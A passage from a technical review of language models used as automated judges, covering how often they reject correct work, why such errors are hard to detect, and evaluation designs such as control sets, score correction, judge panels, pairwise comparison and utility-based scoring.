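The highest false-rejection rate in the physics audit, roughly 65%, came from a rule-based grader on questions with definite answers that physicists could check. On university proofs, where correctness is harder to establish, the strictest judge was a language model, which rejected 12.3% of the sound ones. This gap reflects the type of judge more than the field, so it isn't good evidence that false rejection is more common where correctness is easier to establish.

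A fairer comparison keeps the judge constant and varies what it knows. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected far more of the correct answers about solar cells without the answer key than with it. This result and the difficulty result in mathematics are good reasons to believe that a judge rejects more correct work when it knows less. But the ground truth was equally firm throughout both experiments, and only the judge's access to it, or its ability to work it out, changed.

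When a field has little ground truth, the judge usually lacks the relevant knowledge too, since a model is unlikely to know what no expert knows. That makes the claim plausible for philosophy or research strategy, but it is still an inference, because no study in the last two rows of the table measures a false-rejection rate against an established truth. *SoundnessBench* comes closest. In that study, a more aggressive prompt alone sharply raised one model's rate, so the wording of a prompt may matter more than the field.

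A more serious objection is that studies often find judges too lenient. The pattern in *QEDBENCH* looks like the reverse of the difficulty result. Judges were most generous in combinatorics, where the solvers struggled most, and some were harsher than the experts in complex analysis, where proofs often follow a standard method.

However, some of this pattern results from how many proofs in each subject are good. If nearly every proof deserves full marks, almost any error a judge makes will be a mark that is too low, while if most proofs are bad, the judge has far more room to mark too high. The average difference between the judge's marks and the expert's can therefore change sign between subjects even if the judge's error rates stay the same. The published averages don't show how much of the pattern this explains.

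There is moderately strong evidence that false rejections become more common as a judge reaches the limits of its knowledge, but weak evidence for the broader claim that they are more common in fields with little ground truth.

### Are they harder to detect?

The evidence that judges reject correct work is much stronger in the physics case, partly because the auditors could establish the right answer. This let them identify 95 false rejections, while *TASTE* could only report that a model and a researcher preferred different proposals.

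Errors in the ground truth also make it harder to tell real false rejections from apparent ones. Suppose half of a large set of answers are correct, and a judge rejects 5% of the correct ones and 90% of the wrong ones. Experts label the answers but mislabel some at random. An auditor who trusts the labels would look for answers that the experts called correct and the judge rejected. Those would include both correct answers that the judge wrongly rejected and wrong answers that the experts mislabeled.

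| Share of labels that are wrong | Apparent false-rejection rate | Share of apparent cases that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 85% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 33% |
| 25% | 26.3% | 14% |

The judge is the same in every row. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, its false-rejection rate appears more than five times as high as it really is, and six of every seven cases the auditor examines are the experts' mistakes. Errors that experts and judges share are worse, because the auditor never sees a sound argument that both reject.

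Markers can disagree even on simple questions. Three people marked the Durham team's school and textbook questions with the official answers in front of them, and all three agreed on 77%. Most of the rest had a two-to-one majority, which is good enough for most purposes but not for classifying every rare disagreement.

Yeadon and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between models can be used to detect their mistakes. For each piece of work, they compared the spread of the five models' marks with the gap between the models' average mark and the human one. The rank correlation was 0.85 on the school and textbook questions, so the models tended to disagree most where their average was furthest from the human mark. It fell to 0.40 on Durham's own exam questions and to −0.28 on the essays, where disagreement did not help identify errors.

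This fits the claim, with two reservations. The human essay marks were so noisy that the measured "error" is partly the markers' own. The programming plots are an exception, since the correlation was only 0.13 even though people marked them fairly consistently. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that disagreement reveals errors only when a question has a unique, verifiable answer. An open-ended task may lack such an answer even if experts agree well about quality.

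### Do they last longer and shape what follows?

False rejections can last a long time even when there is a definite correct answer. SWE-bench Verified was in use for eighteen months before OpenAI abandoned it. The Yale team was still finding faults in Humanity's Last Exam fourteen months after FutureHouse warned about it. Anyone with the right training could have found the faults earlier, but few people had a reason to spend the time.

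No comparable figures exist for fields with less evidence to check judgments against. But novel papers are slow to gather citations, and the outcomes of rejected proposals are missing, which suggests that mistakes in these fields could last at least as long.

Ansari and colleagues warn that training models to score higher on flawed benchmarks could penalise correct reasoning, but they did not train any models to test this. The Qwen team's step scorers show that errors in labels can pass into a new judge, since changing only the labels greatly changed how many correct solutions a scorer rejected. It is still unknown whether these errors then make solvers abandon valid methods, and all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where ground truth is firm.

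The harm to research also depends on how good the rejected ideas are. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had language-model agents read a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with papers the same community published in 2026. Experts reviewed work from both groups without knowing which group it came from. The machine proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. *IdeaTaste* takes this as a sign that these ideas were weak directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

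If that is right, a judge that distrusts unusual machine proposals will often be correct, and its prejudice may do little harm on average. But the reviewers were also predicting success, and they may share the taste that led their field to ignore those ideas. A few excellent proposals would also be lost in an average over many poor ones, and in research those few could account for most of the harm.

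In none of the eight cases does an automated judge make a funding decision. The claim about lasting influence is therefore a reasonable warning, with some experimental support for training but none so far for funding.

### How both errors can rise together

When only a judge's strictness changes, as with the aggressive prompt in *SoundnessBench*, it generally makes more of one error and fewer of the other. But losing knowledge can make a judge both reject more correct reasoning and accept more flawed reasoning.

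An automated judge that cannot follow an argument may rely on how the work looks. It could then reject correct reasoning because it looks unusual, and accept fluent writing and standard methods even when they contain errors. This explanation is an inference from several studies, and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

A simple model shows what it would imply. Let $k$ be the chance that the judge can tell whether a piece of work is right. Otherwise, it accepts whatever looks conventional. If a share $u$ of correct work looks unconventional and a share $v$ of wrong work looks conventional, then

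$$\text{false-rejection rate} = (1-k)\,u, \qquad \text{false-acceptance rate} = (1-k)\,v$$

Both rates rise as $k$ falls. The table uses invented values of 5% for $u$ and 80% for $v$, on the assumption that most work looks conventional whether or not it is right.

| Chance that the judge can tell | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Correct but unconventional work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
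| 95% | 4% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% | 1.5% | 30% |
| 30% | 56% | 3.5% | 70% |

The two middle columns show that the judge in the bottom row is far too lenient, but they don't show that it also rejects 70% of the correct work that looks unusual. A judge reported to be too lenient can therefore still have a serious bias against unconventional reasoning, although the reported leniency is not evidence of that bias.

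Several findings fit parts of this account. In *QEDBENCH*, the grading of two lenient judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, correlated with the density of mathematical typesetting in a proof. The correlations were only about 0.16, so typesetting accounts for less than 3% of the variation. GPT-5.2 Pro, a more accurate judge, did not show this pattern. Tu and colleagues found both parts of the effect in GPT-4o. It accepted many more wrong answers when it saw the solver's reasoning, but when that reasoning began with irrelevant facts, it accepted many fewer answers, right or wrong.

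The two reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues tested also made more errors of both kinds on harder problems. The account predicts this, but a judge that compared every answer with its own faulty solution would produce a similar pattern, whether or not the answer used a conventional method.

One of the student solutions collected by Mao and colleagues shows how a familiar phrase can stand in for an argument. The student had to find the area of a triangle with one angle of 60°, given that two sides added up to 6 and that the ratio of each side to the sine of the opposite angle was $2\sqrt{3}$. The student wrote that all three sides are 3 "by the Law of Cosines" and gave the correct area. The missing algebra is short. The side opposite the 60° angle is $2\sqrt{3}\sin 60^\circ = 3$, and the law then gives

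$$9 = a^2 + c^2 - ac = (a+c)^2 - 3ac = 36 - 3ac$$

so $ac = 9$ and both sides are 3. Gemini decided that naming the law implied this work and awarded 14 marks out of 14, while the expert awarded 9. Gemini was right about the mathematics, but a student who had guessed that the triangle was equilateral could have written the same sentence. It is doubtful that an unfamiliar method with the same gap would have received such a generous reading.

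Model training might add to the effect. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* raises the possibility that safety training makes models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, but does not test it.

To test the mechanism, researchers would need four solutions to each problem: a valid conventional one, a valid unconventional one, and a flawed version of each with the same kind of mistake. Specialists or a proof checker would confirm which are valid. The unconventional solution must be no harder to follow than the conventional one, or researchers couldn't tell whether the judge was reacting to strangeness or difficulty. The same judge would then mark solutions to problems it can nearly always solve and to problems it rarely can.

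If the account is right, the judge will treat the two routes almost equally on problems it understands. On problems it doesn't understand, it will accept more incorrect conventional solutions and reject more correct unconventional ones. If it instead becomes equally lenient towards both routes, then lack of understanding makes judges accept solutions too readily without making them favor conventional ones. About 200 solutions of each kind would be enough to distinguish a 10% rejection rate from a 20% rate with reasonable confidence.

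## Evaluation designs that reveal or reduce false rejections

### Mixing in work known to be correct

The most direct way to measure a judge's false-rejection rate is to give it work that experts have confirmed is correct and count the rejections. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides several test sets of this kind. The science set has 191 correct and 191 flawed solutions to graduate-level questions. Experts, most of them with doctorates, checked the correct solutions and revised or rewrote 45. For the medical set, GPT-4 answered exam questions chosen because it usually got them wrong, and clinicians examined its answers.

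| Judge | Science: correct solutions rejected | Science: flawed solutions accepted | Medicine: correct answers rejected | Medicine: flawed answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 4% | 6% | 44% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42% | 8% | 5% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 25% | 2% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 32% | 0% | 76% |
| o3-mini | 45% | 4% | 0% | 22% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini caught 96% of the flawed science solutions, so they would have looked like excellent judges of science if the test had not included correct solutions too. But they were much too harsh in science and too lenient in medicine. The science results resemble those of a judge that compares each answer with its own, though familiarity may also have affected the results, because a language model wrote the correct medical answers, while the science solutions started from explanations by human experts.

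The mix of controls matters as much as having them. In Nusrat's medical physics benchmark, the twelve models rejected between 0% and 85% of the correct calculations when they were given only a colleague's result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 seemed fairly reliable, rejecting 11%. Nusrat then tested it on 20 versions of one calculation, which gives the amount of radiation a machine must emit to deliver a dose. The machine's output had been measured slightly farther from the source than the point being treated, so the calculation needs a correction for distance. Sonnet 5.5 rejected 19 of the 20 correct results, each time proposing a value without the correction, and accepted all 20 results that left it out.

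Nusrat chose this calculation after seeing the main results, so 95% isn't an estimate of how often this happens. It does show that a judge with a modest average can reject nearly all the correct work that conflicts with one of its beliefs.

A test for this problem needs to separate conventional from unconventional solutions, and neither benchmark does. The correct but unconventional solutions could be second and third solutions to solved problems, or valid counterexamples to false claims. Developers don't need many to catch a serious bias. A judge that rejects 5% of them has only a 4.6% chance of accepting 60 in a row, so 60 straight acceptances would be decent evidence that a judge's false rejection rate is below 5%, at least for similar solutions.

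Confirming that the controls are correct takes the most effort. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question, and for 97 of the 319 questions neither of the two assigned clinicians chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues left those questions out of their tests. In philosophy or research strategy, a developer could test with arguments that experts once dismissed and later accepted, but a current model's training data probably includes how those disputes ended.

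### Re-marking a random sample

Controls may differ from the work a judge normally marks, so experts should also re-mark a random sample of both the real work it accepted and the real work it rejected, without knowing which is which.

Auditing only the rejections can make a score less accurate. Suppose a judge rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, and a solver gets 500 of 1,000 questions right. The judge accepts 475 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, for a score of 52.5%. Auditors then re-mark all 475 rejections, find the 25 correct answers among them, and raise the score to 55%. Every change they made was right, but the score is now further from the true 50% because they didn't check the accepted answers, 50 of which were wrong.

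If the solver gets 900 right instead, the judge accepts 865 answers and rejects 135. Experts who re-mark 100 of each would expect to find about 33 correct answers among the rejections and one wrong answer among the acceptances. Scaled up to all the answers, this means the judge rejects 45 correct answers and accepts about 855, a false-rejection rate of 5%. The estimated false-acceptance rate is much less reliable. It would be 22% rather than about 10% if the sample of acceptances happened to contain three wrong answers instead of one.

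Experts would need about 97 hours to re-mark 200 answers at 29 minutes each. Where there is little ground truth to check against, they may share the judge's bias and confirm its mistakes.

### Correcting the score

Once both error rates are known, a formula can correct the judge's score without any further marking. Let $p$ be the true share of correct work, $a$ the false-rejection rate and $c$ the false-acceptance rate. The judge accepts a share

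$$s = p(1-a) + (1-p)c$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{s - c}{1 - a - c}$$

For the judge that accepted 865 of 1,000 answers, this is

$$\frac{0.865 - 0.10}{1 - 0.05 - 0.10} = \frac{0.765}{0.85} = 0.90$$

which is the solver's true accuracy. The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models. It breaks down when the two error rates add up to 1, a case that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explicitly excludes. Such a judge accepts correct and wrong work equally often, so its verdicts carry no information.

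A more common problem is that the judge's error rates differ between kinds of work. Suppose two models both get 90% of problems right. Unconventional solutions make up 5% of the first model's correct work and half of the second's. The judge rejects 40% of correct unconventional solutions and 1% of correct conventional ones, and accepts 10% of wrong solutions of either kind. It scores the first model at 88.3% and the second at 72.6%. If a developer measures the judge's error rates on the first model's work and uses them to correct both scores, the results are 90% and 71.9%. The correction widens the gap from 15.8 to 18.1 points, even though the models are equally accurate.

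This also happens with real data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark answers by two small models. In biology, the denominator $1-a-c$ for one judge was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. At 0.09, a one-percentage-point error in the observed score shifts the corrected score by about 11 points. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result that favoured the wrong model.

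Measuring the rates separately for each model avoids this but requires more expert marking. Measuring them separately for conventional and unconventional work also helps, but is harder to organise because somebody has to sort the work first. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if the judge is no more capable than the model it marks, no statistical correction for the judge's errors can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

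### More than one reference solution

Numerical answers, formal proof checking and training on expert ratings each help in particular fields. Other remedies apply more widely, but researchers have mostly measured their effect on overall accuracy, so readers often have to infer the effect on false rejections.

One design compares each submission with the closest of several reference solutions, as Mahdavi and colleagues do with olympiad solutions from an online forum. On 90 difficult problems marked from 0 to 7, their grader was off by 1.76 points on average without references. The closest reference alone reduced this error to 1.58, and a marking scheme built from that reference reduced it to 1.26. Running the same grader repeatedly and averaging the marks gave no consistent improvement, so the extra computing doesn't explain the gain. The extra computing is also modest, because the system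 can group the references and write the schemes in advance.

Most of this gain probably came from fewer generous marks, because the original grader already recognised complete solutions well and mainly gave too much credit to weak ones. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* offers similar evidence. It examined the 20 largest disagreements to see why references help, and 80% involved polished proofs with fundamental errors.

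One of Mahdavi's variants looks more promising for unconventional work because it awards points for proving the same intermediate results as the reference, or equivalent ones, even if the steps between them differ. It would be safer if the grader responded to a contradiction with the reference by checking both solutions instead of treating it as proof of an error. The grading prompt in *QED-Nano* orders its priorities better, putting mathematical validity first and the reference solution last.

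These designs don't help with unsolved problems. In philosophy, giving a judge several reference arguments could at least stop it from treating one tradition as the standard for correctness, but wouldn't establish which argument is right.

### Objections that someone can check

Evaluators could also require a judge to name a specific error, such as a faulty step or a counterexample, before it rejects anything, and uphold the rejection only if a person or program confirms the error. When GPT-4o called two valid steps in the jewelry problem calculation errors, a calculator would have shown that both were correct.

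Having a judge name the error it found protects against false rejections only if the named error is then checked. Judges given a false reference for physics solutions often blamed a specific step that was correct. In Nusrat's benchmark, Sonnet 5.5 raised 16 false alarms about results and gave a corrected value each time, but all 16 values were wrong. An independent calculation would have exposed these mistakes.

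Requiring judges to identify the actual error before rejecting a solution would let more flawed solutions through, because judges often detect that something is wrong without finding what it is. On the flawed science solutions in *FindTheFlaws*, o3-mini reported an error in 96% but identified the actual one in only 62%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 75% and 41%. Under this requirement, o3-mini would accept 38% of flawed solutions instead of 4%, and GPT-4o would accept 59% instead of 25%.

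Those figures are probably too pessimistic, because another language model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and some of the "wrong" objections may have been legitimate. Even a model given the correct and flawed solutions side by side matched the experts only 74% of the time. There is still a trade-off, so this remedy suits a developer who would rather check a few bad solutions than lose a good one.

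Checking the judge's objection can work even with little ground truth if the objection is easier to settle than the conclusion. Experts had little trouble rejecting the stock objection about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, without needing to agree about ethics. But a program couldn't have made that judgment, so experts have to review every rejection.

### Letting the solver reply

The solver could answer objections to its reasoning before the judge decides. This should help most when a valid argument skips a step or uses a method that the judge misread, because the solver can supply the step or explain the method.

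The evidence comes mainly from experiments on debate between models. In several experiments reviewed by Recchia and colleagues, judges were generally more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. The judges were choosing between answers, usually on reading comprehension, so these results provide little evidence about how often a reply prevents a valid but unusual solution from being rejected.

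Replies can also lead a judge to accept wrong solutions. Suppose that, for the earlier judge that rejects 45 correct answers and 90 wrong ones, replies overturn 60% of the mistaken rejections and 20% of the justified ones. The false-rejection rate falls from 5% to 2%, but the false-acceptance rate rises from 10% to 28%. The 60% and 20% are invented, but GPT-4o readily accepted wrong answers once it had seen DeepSeek's reasoning, which suggests that the risk is not small. Letting a critic respond last would limit the risk but also bring back some of the false rejections.

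The exchange needs no answer key and only a few more model calls, so it is easy to use where few verified answers exist. But it favours the answer that is easiest to defend. Recchia and colleagues point out that a model may reach the right answer through pattern recognition that it can't put into words, and then do better in debate by defending a different answer. A sound idea from an unfamiliar tradition could be at the same disadvantage.

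### Letting the judge abstain

An automated judge can be allowed to abstain when it doesn't understand an argument. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software for grading by rubric in which "cannot assess" is a possible verdict on each criterion. The user then chooses whether to skip that criterion, count it as zero, give partial credit or fail it.

Letting a judge report that it can't assess a criterion may not reduce false rejections if the system then scores that criterion as zero. Suppose a rubric has four equal criteria, and the judge finds three satisfied and can't assess the fourth. If the fourth counts as zero, the work scores 75%, the same as if the judge had found a fault. If the system skips the fourth, the work scores 100%. But skipping lets obscure work score well on just the parts the judge could follow, so it will raise false acceptances. Sending the work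 to a person avoids both problems but costs more.

Disagreement between judges may signal when a person should review a verdict. Kohli had nine models decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their majority verdict with that of 100 people. The majority verdict was wrong on 9.1% of the 319 items where all nine models agreed, and on 36.9% of the other 681. A person who reviewed every disagreement would examine about two thirds of the items and see roughly 90% of the errors.

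Letting a judge abstain still leaves the troubling errors, because a judge that is confident an unusual argument is wrong won't abstain. Abstention makes sense where there is little ground truth, but people then have to decide, and if they also distrust unfamiliar work, they may reject it just as the judge would have.

### Panels and their shared mistakes

Adding judges can correct one model's blind spots only if the other judges don't share them. Suppose three judges each reject 10% of correct work and accept 20% of wrong work, and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote rejects 2.8% of correct work and accepts 10.4% of wrong work. If one vote is enough for acceptance, the panel rejects only 0.1% of correct work but accepts 49% of wrong work. If the three judges always make the same mistakes, the rates stay at 10% and 20% under any voting rule.

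Real panels are uncomfortably close to that last case. Kohli measured how strongly the errors of each pair of judges correlated and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is their average correlation. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise that number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

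All nine judges, which came from seven companies, were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, less than one such item would have been expected. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The panel matched its best member on one of the three sets of sentences and did worse on the other two, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The answer counted as correct was the one most people chose, which is a debatable standard for ambiguous sentences.

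Panels can still be worth having. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of judges and prompts to check product labels for online shops. By the same formula, these were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from another company helped more than adding a new prompt. But averaging doesn't correct a mistake the judges share, as when Yeadon and colleagues gave their committee an incorrect reference solution.

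Panels of models are tempting to use where ground truth is scarce, because they can run without it. But when five models all reject an argument, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because models that learned the same conventions could all reject it for the same bad reason. Nobody appears to have measured whether the models' errors correlate more strongly on unconventional work, although that would be fairly simple to add to these studies.

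### Comparing two pieces instead of scoring one

Scores for single pieces of work are often unstable. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, when a judge rated the same response ten times, at least 20% of the ratings differed from the most common rating, and different responses often tied. Comparing two pieces forces the judge to find a difference. Comparison may also help unusual work, because a rubric gives no points for qualities that its author didn't foresee.

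*JudgmentBench* (2026) tests rubric scoring and direct comparison on 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three versions of each piece of work, prompted to produce three levels of quality. Practising lawyers then gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons. The rankings from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, while those from rubric scores had an average correlation of 0.150. Comparisons also took less than half the time. The pattern was similar when language models did the judging.

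With three versions per task, swapping two neighbours in the ranking reduces the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so an average of 0.908 is about what one such swap in five or six of the 30 tasks would produce. That result is impressive, but "quality" here means whatever the prompts changed, and those differences may be unusually easy to see side by side. The study doesn't test whether a correct but odd piece would rank above a polished, conventional one. GPT-4's preference for its own replies also suggests that comparison doesn't remove a judge's taste for the familiar.

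Some of the trouble with rubrics may come from splitting quality into too many criteria. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five ways of scoring single responses on four benchmarks that experts had graded. One overall rubric worked best, and splitting it into separate criteria consistently did worse. In several cases the single rubric was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders and cost less than a thousandth as much. *Autorubric* instead judges each criterion separately, partly so that users can see which criteria are unreliable. This helps users find false rejections, even if the total score is less accurate.

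Comparing two pieces doesn't show whether either is good enough, because the judge has to pick a winner even when both proofs are wrong or both are correct. A developer who needs a pass mark can include a few pieces that experts consider barely acceptable and see which submissions beat them. Comparison needs no answer key, so it is more useful than most remedies when few verified answers exist. But the judges of AI safety proposals also compared pairs, and even the best did only slightly better than chance.

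### Accepting more than one verdict as right

Sometimes the test is at fault because it allows only one correct verdict where experts would accept two. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) contrasts the usual forced choice with a method in which raters select every verdict they consider reasonable.

Suppose ten experts assess an argument. Four think it is clearly sound. The other six think "sound" and "flawed" are both defensible, but pick "flawed" when forced to choose. The official verdict is then "flawed", six votes to four, and a judge that accepts the argument is marked wrong. If the experts can select both verdicts, all ten select "sound" and six also select "flawed", so the test no longer penalises a judge for accepting the argument. A "maybe" option can carry the same information if raters are instructed to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

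This method works better than any answer key when there is little ground truth, and it requires little beyond clearer instructions. However, it only changes which verdicts count as errors. A judge that rejects every disputed argument would pass as long as rejection was one of the reasonable verdicts, and a judge that accepts them all would usually pass too. To catch the judge that always rejects, a developer would have to look at the disputed cases together and ask why it never accepted one.

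### Scoring a solution by what it helps to solve

The most original proposal, from *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is to avoid judging the argument directly. It rests on the idea that a correct solution to a hard problem should help with similar problems, including some whose answers are known.

The method begins with a research problem and several proposed solutions. An expert writes one or two related questions that use the same central idea and have known answers. A language model then sees the original problem with one proposed solution as a worked example, and attempts a related question. It does this many times, and the solution's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer:

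$$U(C) = \frac{\text{correct attempts after seeing solution } C}{\text{all attempts after seeing solution } C}$$

The system repeats this for every proposed solution and ranks them by score.

One of the problems comes down to counting certain groups of elements, called left cells, in an algebraic structure of type $D_8$. The correct count is 11,504, but a wrong solution assumes that the number of cells equals the number of another kind of object and answers 170. A related question is to find the same quantity for type $E_7$. A model that copies the false assumption should get that wrong too, and the checker will catch the error because the answer for $E_7$ is known.

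Mathematics faculty wrote 70 original problems and 122 variants. For each problem, the team collected an expert's solution and nine by language models. Four of the nine were correct, so a random pick among them would be right 44% of the time. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged the solutions directly, its top choice was correct 67.2% of the time, compared with 76.3% using the new method. The three other models also improved, by 2.5 to 14.5 percentage points. Both methods ran 64 times on each solution, so extra computing doesn't explain the gain.

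The method also gave high scores to fewer wrong solutions. Two of the direct judges scored 53% of wrong solutions above the average for that problem, compared with between 8% and 14% under the new method. The two approaches seem to catch somewhat different errors, since for one model, combining both scores classified solutions more accurately (80%) than the direct score (67%) or the new score (73%) alone.

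The experts' solutions give some reason to hope that the new method would favour correct but unusual solutions. They were often brief and relied on intuition, unlike the long, orderly solutions that models write. GPT-OSS-120B gave them an above-average score 44% of the time when judging directly and 57% of the time with the new method. Correct solutions by language models did worse with the new method than with direct judging. For one Qwen model, the share with above-average scores fell from 90% to 52%. The new method seems to remove the judge's bias toward familiar presentation. But a brief solution can still use the standard approach, and the study didn't separate unusual presentation from unusual reasoning.

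The choice of related questions could easily bring the bias back. For example, the usual way to check whether 91 is prime is to try small divisors, which gives $91 = 7 \times 13$. A less usual way is to write 91 as $10^2 - 3^2$, which factorises as $(10-3)(10+3)$. If the related question is about 8,633, the unusual solution helps more, because $8633 = 93^2 - 4^2 = 89 \times 97$, and trying divisors would mean going as far as 89. If it is about 8,637, the usual solution helps more, because 3 divides it. Both solutions for 91 are correct, and their ranking depends on which related question the expert picked.

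Son and colleagues told their experts to write variants that become straightforward once someone understands the original problem, for example by reusing the same key step. An expert will naturally think of the key step in their own solution, so a valid solution that avoids this step may be less helpful for solving the variants. A valid solution that relies on a trick specific to the original problem may also help less. The model also has to be able to apply the method it has just read, and an argument that is too unfamiliar for it to judge may be too unfamiliar for it to use. Writing variants around several different solutions would reduce the dependence on the expert's key step, but would not make unfamiliar arguments easier for the model to use.

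The faculty received about $600 for each package of a problem, its variants and their solutions. Eight attempts gave scores close to those from 64, so the method could use much less computing than the experiment did. Automatically written questions also worked well in a smaller test with graduate-level problems, though the team relied on agreement between language models to decide which answers were right. On easier competition problems, direct judging did better. Its top choice was correct 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% when using related questions. A model that can solve the related question anyway gains little from the example.

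The method can therefore work when nobody knows the answer to the original question, as long as someone knows the answers to neighbouring questions. Research mathematics often meets that condition. A proposal in AI safety might meet it if a small version of the experiment is quick to run. For an argument about whether a chatbot is conscious, the neighbouring questions are about as hard to check as the original.
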